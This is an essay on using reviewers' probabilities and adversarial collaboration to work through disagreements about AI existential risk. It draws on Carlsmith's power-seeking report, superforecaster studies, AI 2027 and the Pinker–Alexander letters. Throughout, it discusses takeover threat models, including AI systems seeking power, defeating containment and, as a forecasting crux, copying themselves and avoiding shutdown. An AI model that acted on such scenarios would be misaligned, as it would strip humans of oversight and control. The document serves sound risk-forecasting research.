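Carlsmith's post *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* includes a table of twelve reviewers' probabilities and main objections. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to above 77%. Eight of the reviewers appear below alongside Carlsmith. The probability for each premise assumes that the earlier premises hold.

| Reviewer | 1. Possible by 2070 | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. This is a catastrophe | Overall | Main objections |
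|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | Too little argument that AI would seek power; permanent loss of control is very unlikely |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | Such AI is further off; training it not to seek power may be easy |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | Such AI is further off; rivals and other AI tools would contain it |
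| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | Early problems would lead people to fix the systems |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | Huge failures are somewhat easier to avoid; perhaps humans should have handed over power anyway |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | Too little on the balance between safe and unsafe AI, and on people giving AI power willingly |
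| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | With many developers, avoiding every dangerous release is hard |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | Such AI may arrive by about 2030; useful warnings may never come |

Most of these reviewers' estimates on incentives were within ten percentage points of Carlsmith's, so he had little reason to rewrite that part of the report. The reviewers' estimates of the probability that safe systems would be much harder to build ranged from 0.1% to 80%, and their estimates of the probability that humanity would lose power ranged from 0.5% to 95%.

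A total close to the author's can hide large disagreements. The software engineer's 2% is not far from Carlsmith's 5%, but the engineer was much more worried than Carlsmith on three premises and much less worried on the fourth. If the engineer came to believe that early warnings would fail, and adopted Carlsmith's 65% for that premise, their total would rise to about 15%.

Some reviews don't fit the table's format. Soares used three premises instead of six, and two other reviewers left one premise without a probability. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he distrusted the long chain of premises.

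### Splitting the gap between two estimates

Since Aschenbrenner kept three of Carlsmith's probabilities, the whole gap between their totals comes from the other three premises.

If an author measures each premise's effect in percentage points, the result depends on the order of the changes. Replacing Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise with Aschenbrenner's 25% lowers Carlsmith's total by 3.2 points if that change comes first, but by only 0.8 points if it comes after the other two.

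In either order, though, that replacement divides the total by 65/25, or 2.6. The other two changes divide it by 2 and 1.9, so the full gap is

2.6 × 2 × 1.9 ≈ 9.9.

The author can use logarithms to turn these factors into shares that add up to 100%. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent that turns 10 into that number, so the logarithm of 10 is 1 and the logarithm of 100 is 2. When numbers are multiplied, their logarithms add, so each premise's share of the gap is the logarithm of its factor divided by the sum of all the logarithms.

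| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.415 | 42% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 0.301 | 30% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.279 | 28% |
| All three | | | 9.9 | 0.995 | 100% |

Aschenbrenner wrote that his two main disagreements with Carlsmith were about whether people could correct the problem and whether losing power would be catastrophic. But the largest single share of the gap between their risk estimates comes from the timing of AI, which he didn't name as a main disagreement. If Carlsmith had fully persuaded him on both main disagreements, Aschenbrenner's total risk estimate would still have been only about 2%.

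The last two premises' combined share of the gap, 58%, is safer to quote than the split between them. Aschenbrenner mostly left milder takeovers out of the fifth premise, and he said he would have given the sixth a lower probability if he had counted them. Counting them would have moved some of the gap from one premise to the other.

By the same calculation, 39% of the gap for Garfinkel comes from the third premise and 30% from the first. Garfinkel also called the third premise the most important point of disagreement. Soares answered Carlsmith's three-premise version. For him, about 55% of the gap comes from the last step, whether dangerous systems in use would cause an existential catastrophe, and only about 10% from timing.

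These shares measure each premise's effect on the total, which can differ from how strongly two people disagree about that premise. Lowering a premise from 50% to 5% divides the total by ten, while raising it from 50% to 95% less than doubles it. Yet both changes move the odds by a factor of 19. A worried reviewer's strong disagreement on one premise can therefore look minor in this kind of table.

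### What the superforecasters disputed

Twenty-one of Good Judgment's superforecasters first reviewed the report individually. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they and other superforecasters could challenge one another, and reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. Carlsmith published the final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

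| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 100% |

A negative share means that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on that premise, which narrowed the gap. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to about 42%, twice his 21%, so they can't have dismissed dangerous AI as science fiction. They disagreed with him most about what would happen next, especially on the fifth premise. Their median estimate was that humanity would have a 95% chance of not permanently losing power, even if AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

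Proving that safe AI is hard to build would do little to change the reviewers' minds, because raising the third premise from 58% to certainty would lift the product only from 0.2% to about 0.4%. Evidence about whether societies recover from such disasters would matter far more.

The superforecasters' stated overall probability, however, was 1%, five times the product of their medians. Such figures can differ because a median drops information about who gave which answers. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the first two people's answers each multiply to 9%, so the median of the three products is 9%.

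The difference can also go the other way. Nine of Carlsmith's twelve earlier reviewers gave a probability for all six premises. Multiplying the median probabilities for each premise gives nearly 10%, but the median of the reviewers' overall estimates is 3.5%. Several reviewers gave one premise a very low probability, which lowered their overall estimates. Because they did this for different premises, it had little effect on the median for each premise.

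The superforecasters' figures have two other possible explanations. The medians include everyone's latest forecast on each question, and different people may have answered different questions. Some forecasters may also have raised their overall estimate to allow for the multiple-stage fallacy. Readers can't measure how much each explanation contributed to the final figures, because the public spreadsheet shows the answers forecasters gave while working alone. It is safest to quote 1% as the superforecasters' view of the risk and use the premise medians only to see where the group differs from Carlsmith.

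Carlsmith also changed a few entries in that spreadsheet after discussing them with Good Judgment. One superforecaster had given two sets of forecasts, based on two definitions of what it means for an AI system to understand the value of power, and Carlsmith averaged them. For another, the data listed 0.01% on several questions where Carlsmith thought the written review supported a different answer, such as "less than 0.5%" or no answer. The changes look reasonable, and he disclosed them. But an author who edits a critic's numbers should also publish the originals, and ideally ask the critic first.

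### Combining the estimates

When an author combines reviewers' estimates into one figure for ease of quoting, the choice of average can determine whether the author's own estimate looks too high or too low. Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave overall figures of 0.00002%, below 0.001%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 3.5%, 9%, 12%, 30%, 65% and above 77%. If the second and last figures are treated as exact, the median is about 3% and the mean about 17%. Carlsmith's 5% therefore looks slightly alarmist compared with the median and complacent compared with the mean.

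Another option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The author multiplies the twelve odds together and takes the twelfth root:

(odds₁ × odds₂ × … × odds₁₂)^(1/12) ≈ 0.013

This converts back to a probability of about 1.3%.

| Rule | All twelve | Without the two lowest | Without the two highest |
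|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.8% | 6.3% | 2% |
| Mean | 17% | 20% | 6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 7.4% | 0.45% |

The mean suits an author who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to have the right probability. The two most worried reviewers, Soares and Kokotajlo, account for about 70% of it. The mean barely changes whether one of the least worried reviewers writes 0.4% or 0.00002%.

Very small estimates strongly affect the geometric mean of odds. It treats the step from 0.00002% to 0.02% as equal to the step from 0.02% to about 17%, because both multiply the odds by 1,000. This makes sense only if reviewers can tell one chance in five million from one in 5,000. If Thorstad had written 0.02% instead of 0.00002%, the combined estimate would have risen from 1.3% to 2.2%. One commenter on Carlsmith's post found Thorstad's figure laughable, while another replied that extremely low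 probabilities are not wrong in principle. A note in Carlsmith's table suggests that the reviewer who gave the second-lowest estimate may have misread the last premise.

A median gives neither extreme this much influence. Using one means treating the middle of the group as the best guide, so the result doesn't reflect how confident the people at the ends are, even if one of them knows something the others don't.

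The results of all three rules also depend on whom the author invited. In a comment under his post, Carlsmith explained that he had sought a few reviewers because they had well-developed views that differed from his in either direction. Others were thoughtful people from different backgrounds, or had responded to a general invitation. He had not prioritized getting the views of mainstream machine-learning researchers. Three more reviewers as worried as Soares would have raised the median from about 3% to 9%. So the combined figure describes this group, and an author shouldn't present it as what experts think. It is better to publish every estimate and, if a single number is necessary, to choose the rule before opening the reviews.

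### Sorting the comments

Once the author has used the numbers to identify which premises are in dispute, the written comments can help explain why. A reviewer may point out a factual error, ask for a missing argument, use a different definition or make a different judgement, and the right response depends on which it is.

When a critic points out a possible factual error, the author needs to check it, correct it if necessary, and recalculate anything that relied on it. Sometimes the error is that the author misread the critic. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who is 80% confident that a trillionfold increase in computing power would produce transformative AI should be at least 40% confident that a millionfold increase would. Carlsmith rejected this because he thought it relied on a much more general rule. After Kokotajlo explained the argument with graphs, Carlsmith admitted that he had read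 it too quickly and misunderstood it, and said he would edit his reply. The correction gave him no reason to change his forecast, because he was less than 80% confident that a trillionfold increase would be enough.

If an argument is missing, the author should try to supply it, and lower the probability if they can't. Carlsmith's report claimed that an AI system with faulty goals would very probably seek power. Garfinkel's counterexample was a system whose trainers penalise it for anything close to violence and for using the only fire exit in its training environment. In a new building, the system uses fire exits but still avoids violence. Its goals are faulty, but it doesn't seek power. Carlsmith agreed that he needed to be clearer about such cases, and that it might be better to ask directly how likely a system is to seek power.

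Differences of definition are easy to mistake for disagreements about AI. Garfinkel and Carlsmith exchanged long comments on whether certain neural networks could plan before they worked out what each meant by "plan". For Carlsmith, a system plans if it chooses what to do partly by simulating the results. Garfinkel also required that the system could improve its decisions by running more simulations, without new experience of the world, as a chess player may find a better move by thinking for longer. Carlsmith labelled these "Joe-planning" and "Ben-planning". He then asked which kind is dangerous and which kind an AI system needs for useful work, which are questions about AI that people can investigate.

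After settling a definition, the author should ask for the reviewer's probability again, because the earlier number was for a different question. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's kind of AI would be possible by 2070, but a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith pointed out that the definitions differ, so both numbers could be right, but he left open whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

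The remaining disagreement is a matter of judgement. Garfinkel accepted that making any technology safe takes extra work, but he thought some failures are much less natural than others. Planes crash unless engineers take care, whereas no sensible way of making trousers produces a pair that explodes. He considered it an open question where AI that kills everyone falls between the two. Carlsmith liked the comparison and said he would feel much better if power-seeking were not a natural failure for such systems. Although they understood each other well on this point, Garfinkel gave the third premise 15% and Carlsmith gave it 40%.

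Rewriting the text won't resolve a disagreement like this, so the author should report both numbers and ask what evidence would bring them closer. The author also shouldn't ignore a reviewer who has a different number but no new argument. Carlsmith thinks that much of the difficulty is in deciding how much weight to give each consideration, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage there.

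### An objection about competing AI systems

Aschenbrenner's main objection combined several of these kinds. He argued that the other powerful AI systems, companies and governments around a dangerous AI system would hold it in check. He compared such a system to China, which he described as a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He wrote that competition keeps such agents under control, and that arguments for an AI takeover tend to assume that one system gets far ahead of everyone else.

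Carlsmith replied that his report didn't depend on a single system taking over. Humanity could also lose power to many AI systems that kept competing with one another. Similarly, no single human rules the world, and humans hold each other in check, but chimpanzees still have almost no say in what happens to them. This part of the dispute was about what the fifth premise covers, so Carlsmith needed to word it more clearly and ask Aschenbrenner whether his 20% included takeovers by many rival systems.

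The chimpanzee comparison shows that rivalry among the strong needn't protect the weak, but humans may not be in the chimpanzees' position, since they will design these systems and, at least at first, control the hardware they run on. Carlsmith therefore distinguished two ways people might keep up. They might learn to build advanced AI that is as capable as power-seeking AI but doesn't seek power. If they fail at this, they might still rely on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, cybersecurity, control of computer chips and existing armies.

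He thought the first would be excellent but perhaps too difficult, and that the second would at best delay the problem. He suspected that they mainly disagreed about how much those other advantages were worth. Neither of them put a number on this difference of judgement. Carlsmith could have asked how likely humans would be to stay in control for 20 years with only the second set of advantages.

Aschenbrenner's remarks about simpler AI tools also exposed a gap in Carlsmith's argument. He had assumed that systems able to plan, and to understand what power would do for them, would outcompete systems that can't. He found this very plausible but not certain, and agreed that it was worth stating openly and questioning. If the assumption is false, it weakens the second premise as well as the fifth, because companies would have less reason to build systems with these abilities.

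Other disagreements in the exchange were partly factual. Aschenbrenner thought governments could stop a rogue system by intercepting shipments of chips or bombing its data centres. Carlsmith answered that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a system that already exists might not need a large share of the world's chips. Someone who knows how much computing power each takes could check that claim. It is harder to check whether governments would act in time. Aschenbrenner cited the suspension of a Covid vaccine over very rare side effects as evidence that societies are too cautious about new technology, while Carlsmith cited risky experiments on viruses as evidence that they sometimes aren't cautious enough.

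Carlsmith sorted the comments himself, and any author in his position may be tempted to treat an objection as a misunderstanding. An author can guard against this by sending the sorted comments back to the reviewer and asking, for each one, whether the proposed change would alter their probability. If Aschenbrenner had read the clarification about rival systems and still answered 20%, Carlsmith would have known that they disagreed about something other than the definition.

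## Working through a disagreement with an opponent

Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner explained their views to each other at length, but their written exchange ended without an agreed test of who was right. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents look for such a test together and agree in advance on its questions and methods. This takes much more time than a written review, so an author would normally try it with only one or two critics, and only on the premises that account for most of their disagreement.

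### How an adversarial collaboration works

The author and the critic begin by summarising each other's position, each revising the summary until the other accepts it. This brings out misunderstandings early, such as the one over the word "plan" that took up several long comments between Carlsmith and Garfinkel.

Both sides then list possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main conclusion. Each should have an answer that both sides can look up by a certain date. "Will AI become dangerous?" has no such answer. "Will an independent tester report by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself to other computers?" comes much closer, though the two sides would still have to agree on who counts as independent.

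Next, each person writes down how likely they think the event is and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. They do this before anyone knows the answer, so that whoever turns out to be wrong can't dismiss the question afterwards. A neutral moderator asks follow-up questions, steps in if the tone turns hostile, and makes sure nobody quietly changes what a question means.

The best cruxes are events that both sides would interpret the same way but consider unequally likely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they will know whether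 that growth happened, and will then nearly agree about extinction.

If Alice and Bob had agreed about the chance of explosive growth and disagreed only about what it would mean, waiting to see whether it happened would have helped much less. The gap between their estimates might widen or narrow, but on average it would stay the same in percentage points, provided Bob remained more worried than Alice whether or not the growth occurred.

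### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about threats to humanity. Over four stages, participants worked first alone and later in teams that mixed the two groups. The organisers rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments.

Few people were persuaded. The median AI specialist's final estimate was a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 (the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Their views of the near future were closer. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists in 2030, but both dates were years too late.

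Some people blamed the lack of agreement on the tournament itself. One participant, Damien Laird, wrote that team members posted fewer comments as the months went by. Another, Peter McCluskey, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he was unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that people could absorb the case for AI risk in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

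If these complaints were right, a smaller group that spent longer on AI alone should have come closer to agreement. The institute tested this the following spring.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

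In this study, an existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This is much narrower than Carlsmith's definition, which would probably also include AI systems taking control of the world but letting billions of people live.

The project ran through April and May 2023. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. They argued on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The callers summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. A member of the research team moderated most of the calls, about 35 in all. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

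| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, nearly all of it because the concerned group became less worried. But little of that change came from the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to discuss regulation. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive.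 The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

The participant who moved probability to a survivable takeover may have been just as worried at the end as at the beginning, because the study's definition excluded that outcome. An author who records only a critic's number can easily mistake such a shift for a concession. All 22 people took part in the discussions, so there was no comparison group of similar people who had only followed the news.

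Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons why people still disagreed. People might not have understood each other or put in enough effort. They might have had different expectations for the years up to 2030, or different expectations for the longer term. Or they might have disagreed about matters beyond AI.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, participants had to name the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants wrote that the sceptics' best arguments were that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theory. The sceptics gave the same arguments for their own side. For the concerned side, they cited rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless.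 One sceptic, writing from the concerned side's perspective, complained about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

Rosenberg and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding and low effort were not the main cause of the disagreement. A typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, which also makes Alexander's explanation less likely.

Still, the two accounts of the sceptics' case don't match completely. The sceptics also argued that there was little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 was too soon to expect systems dangerous enough to cause extinction. Neither point has a separate entry in the study's list of what concerned participants wrote. The point about timing was one of the largest differences between the groups.

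The researchers compared the summaries themselves and did not directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some participants complained that it hadn't. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not.

The sceptics also prepared more than the concerned group. They read Karnofsky's series on the most important century and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had less extra reading and chose to spend less time on preparation. So the study is better evidence that sceptics keep their views after hearing the opposing case than that concerned people do. An author who arranges something similar should give the critic a reading list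 and accept one in return.

### How much the near future could settle

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, until they had 33. Participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. The researchers reworked the best into four more detailed questions, which took about an hour each.

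For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers calculated the remaining figure, the probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen. For example, a concerned participant might put the risk at 25% and expect it to fall to 6.2% after some event with a 20% chance of happening. The two possible outcomes have to average out to the present 25%, so if the event doesn't happen, the participant's estimate should be

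(0.25 − 0.20 × 0.062) / 0.80 ≈ 0.297, or 29.7%.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by how much someone could expect to learn from the answer, and called this its value of information. They used logarithms so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% would not look trivial next to one from 15% to 18%. When someone's estimate moves from p to q, the amount learned is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

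Here ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if the estimate stays the same, and larger moves give larger results. In the example, falling from 25% to 6.2% scores 0.123, while rising from 25% to 29.7% scores only 0.0057. Weighting each by its probability gives the value of the crux:

0.20 × 0.123 + 0.80 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029.

For comparison, the researchers imagined an oracle that could reveal whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For someone who starts at 25%, the same calculation gives the oracle a value of 0.562, so the crux is worth about 5% as much. The best question in the study was worth about 5% or more of the oracle's value for at least half of the concerned participants, and about 10% or more for at least half of the sceptics, although the sceptics started with much less uncertainty to remove.

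This method gives little weight to dramatic events that people consider very unlikely. One question asked about escalating "warning shots", meaning two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In the detailed version of the question, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 1.30% if this happened. But they gave it only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030, so the question scored close to zero. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. An author should still ask critics for them, because they show what would worry a critic, even if they are unlikely to happen soon.

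The table shows some of the median answers. The rows don't average out exactly, because each figure is a separate median.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
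| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The first event was the best shared crux. It depended on tests by METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect them. The concerned participants would have been somewhat reassured if years passed without one. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics thought the event very unlikely, and even if it happened,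 the median sceptic would have put the risk at only 1%.

Someone who starts with a very low estimate can't expect to change it much. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% and sees a 20% chance of later raising it to 1% is contradicting themselves, because a 20% chance of a 1% estimate implies a risk of at least 0.2% now. The sceptics therefore expected small changes partly because of this arithmetic rather than out of stubbornness.

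For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether people they respected would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that such a change would signal important new evidence. Relying on respected people's views is sensible for an individual, but it makes a poor crux for a whole field. If every superforecaster is waiting for other superforecasters to become worried, none of them has said what evidence should worry the first one. An author who gets this answer from a critic should ask what evidence would change the respected colleague's mind.

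Six questions, several of them on popular topics, had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether economic growth would speed up and whether governments would require AI companies to test their models. People on both sides often argue about economic growth, and could do so for years without getting any closer to agreement on extinction.

The scores are rough, partly because participants could interpret "if this happens" in two ways. Most seem to have asked what the event would reveal about the world rather than what it would cause. Someone who expects strict regulation to make AI safer might still raise their estimate of the risk when it passed, since governments might have acted only because AI had become frightening. People also imagine different events when they read the same words. A worried person asked about an AI that resists being shut down may picture a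 system defying a government, while a sceptic may think of harmless behaviour that technically qualifies.

Answers also changed with time and wording. In the ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if there were escalating warning shots. In the more detailed version, the figure was 17%, which was lower than the forecast without warning shots. Both answers are defensible, because deadly accidents are evidence of danger but may also frighten governments into acting. An author should ask critics to write down the reason for a conditional forecast, so that readers can see which effect they had in mind.

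Near-term events may explain more of the disagreement than these results suggest. The researchers might have missed better questions, and they didn't ask what people would believe if several of the events happened together. But events before 2030 may not reveal much about the decades between then and 2100.

### The longer future and general outlook

The groups agreed more about the long term than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Both groups also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in people's well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

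The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed largely about how quickly AI would gain power. The median concerned participant predicted that AI would have as much power over humans in 2045 as humans had over other species in 2023, while the median sceptic predicted 2450. The concerned group placed most of the danger before 2100, and the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

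Forecasts for a thousand years ahead are close to guesswork, and many participants stressed their uncertainty. The wider question also combined outcomes that the two groups may have weighted differently, so 30% and 40% don't necessarily describe similar futures. Even so, the answers show that the sceptics think AI could eventually have major effects, contrary to a common view of them. Several of them said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be far too high. An author can easily find this kind of agreement by asking for the probability of catastrophe by several dates instead of one.

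The last explanation was a difference in general outlook. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived, and feared that people might fare as badly beside something much more intelligent. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use in forecasting.

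Each starting point leaves out something the other side considers important. Slow change in the past is weak evidence about a technology that could speed up its own development. But unlike mammoths, which didn't design the humans who hunted them, people will design AI systems. An author and a critic who recognise these gaps can at least discuss which past cases resemble the present one and why, instead of arguing about the final percentage.

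Unlike the groups that solved the card puzzle, the participants had no answer that one of them could prove to the others. Rosenberg and colleagues think their results raise the question of how much beliefs about AI risk depend on explicit arguments, and how much on outlooks that are hard to put into words or on motives unrelated to the truth.

### When opponents agree

In 2025, two groups with opposite reputations also looked for near-term disagreements and had trouble finding any. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

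In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, attended a two-day workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and both sides rewrote it until they thought it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

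The two sides still disagreed "wildly" about the long term. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least 50 more years. The three *AI 2027* authors who contributed thought strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, would more likely than not arrive within ten years. But both sides thought AI systems might soon match human experts on most existing tests and yet, even in 2029, still sometimes fail to book a flight. They also expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with most people still in jobs and AI systems unable to discover new science independently.

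Events contradicted that last expectation within about a year. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, averaging three hours of computing time on each, according to *AI #189* by the blogger thezvi. In November, Anthropic's AI model Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*. The OpenAI results are the clearer case of independent discovery, since a person worked on the Riemann proof. The essay made no exception for mathematics, though someone could defend its forecast by arguing that mathematics isn't science because it needs no experiments.

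Opponents can share a mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Readers might reasonably have treated this forecast as especially safe because the people who made it disagreed about almost everything else. But in 2025 both sides were looking at the same AI systems, which were good at tests and unreliable at ordinary tasks, so their errors on this question were correlated even though their long-term views were far apart. The two groups in the 2023 study had likewise both thought it unlikely that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030.

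The essay's wording also hid a difference in confidence. Everyone agreed that strong AGI would "probably" not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this easily, but the *AI 2027* team only barely did. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, so he must have thought there was a substantial chance that it would arrive before 2029. A joint statement should therefore give each person's probability for each forecast, so that readers can see which ones one side nearly rejected.

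The essay's policy proposals depended less on its forecasts. Both sides wanted independent audits of advanced AI systems, protection for whistleblowers, and no autonomous control of critical systems by current AI. They also thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning it may not behave as its developers intend. Each side could support these measures on its own view of the future, so they remain reasonable if either view turns out to be wrong, which can make this agreement more useful to decision-makers than a shared prediction.

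The mathematical results did not settle the larger dispute either. Neither group in the 2023 study had expected such results to change its estimate of the risk much.

### Arguing in public

Most people who disagree about AI risk argue in front of an audience, with no moderator and no agreed questions. In autumn 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued this way in a series of open letters.

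The exchange began on 20 September, when Alexander publicly challenged Pinker to a debate, accusing him of calling people who worry about AI paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", since they reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever insults. He had taken part in only one, which an opponent opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's team won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much.

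In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and had wanted to confront him with it sentence by sentence. But he promised to answer Pinker's arguments, and did so before returning to the subject of honour.

One of those arguments was that people who predict an AI disaster treat intelligence as a single quantity that can increase without limit. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that each generation of AI models has been more capable than the last across many tasks, and that nobody has a good reason to expect this to stop just before human level. He quoted sceptical remarks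 Pinker had made in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Pinker had noted that AI systems got a simple question about time wrong, and doubted that they would improve exponentially.

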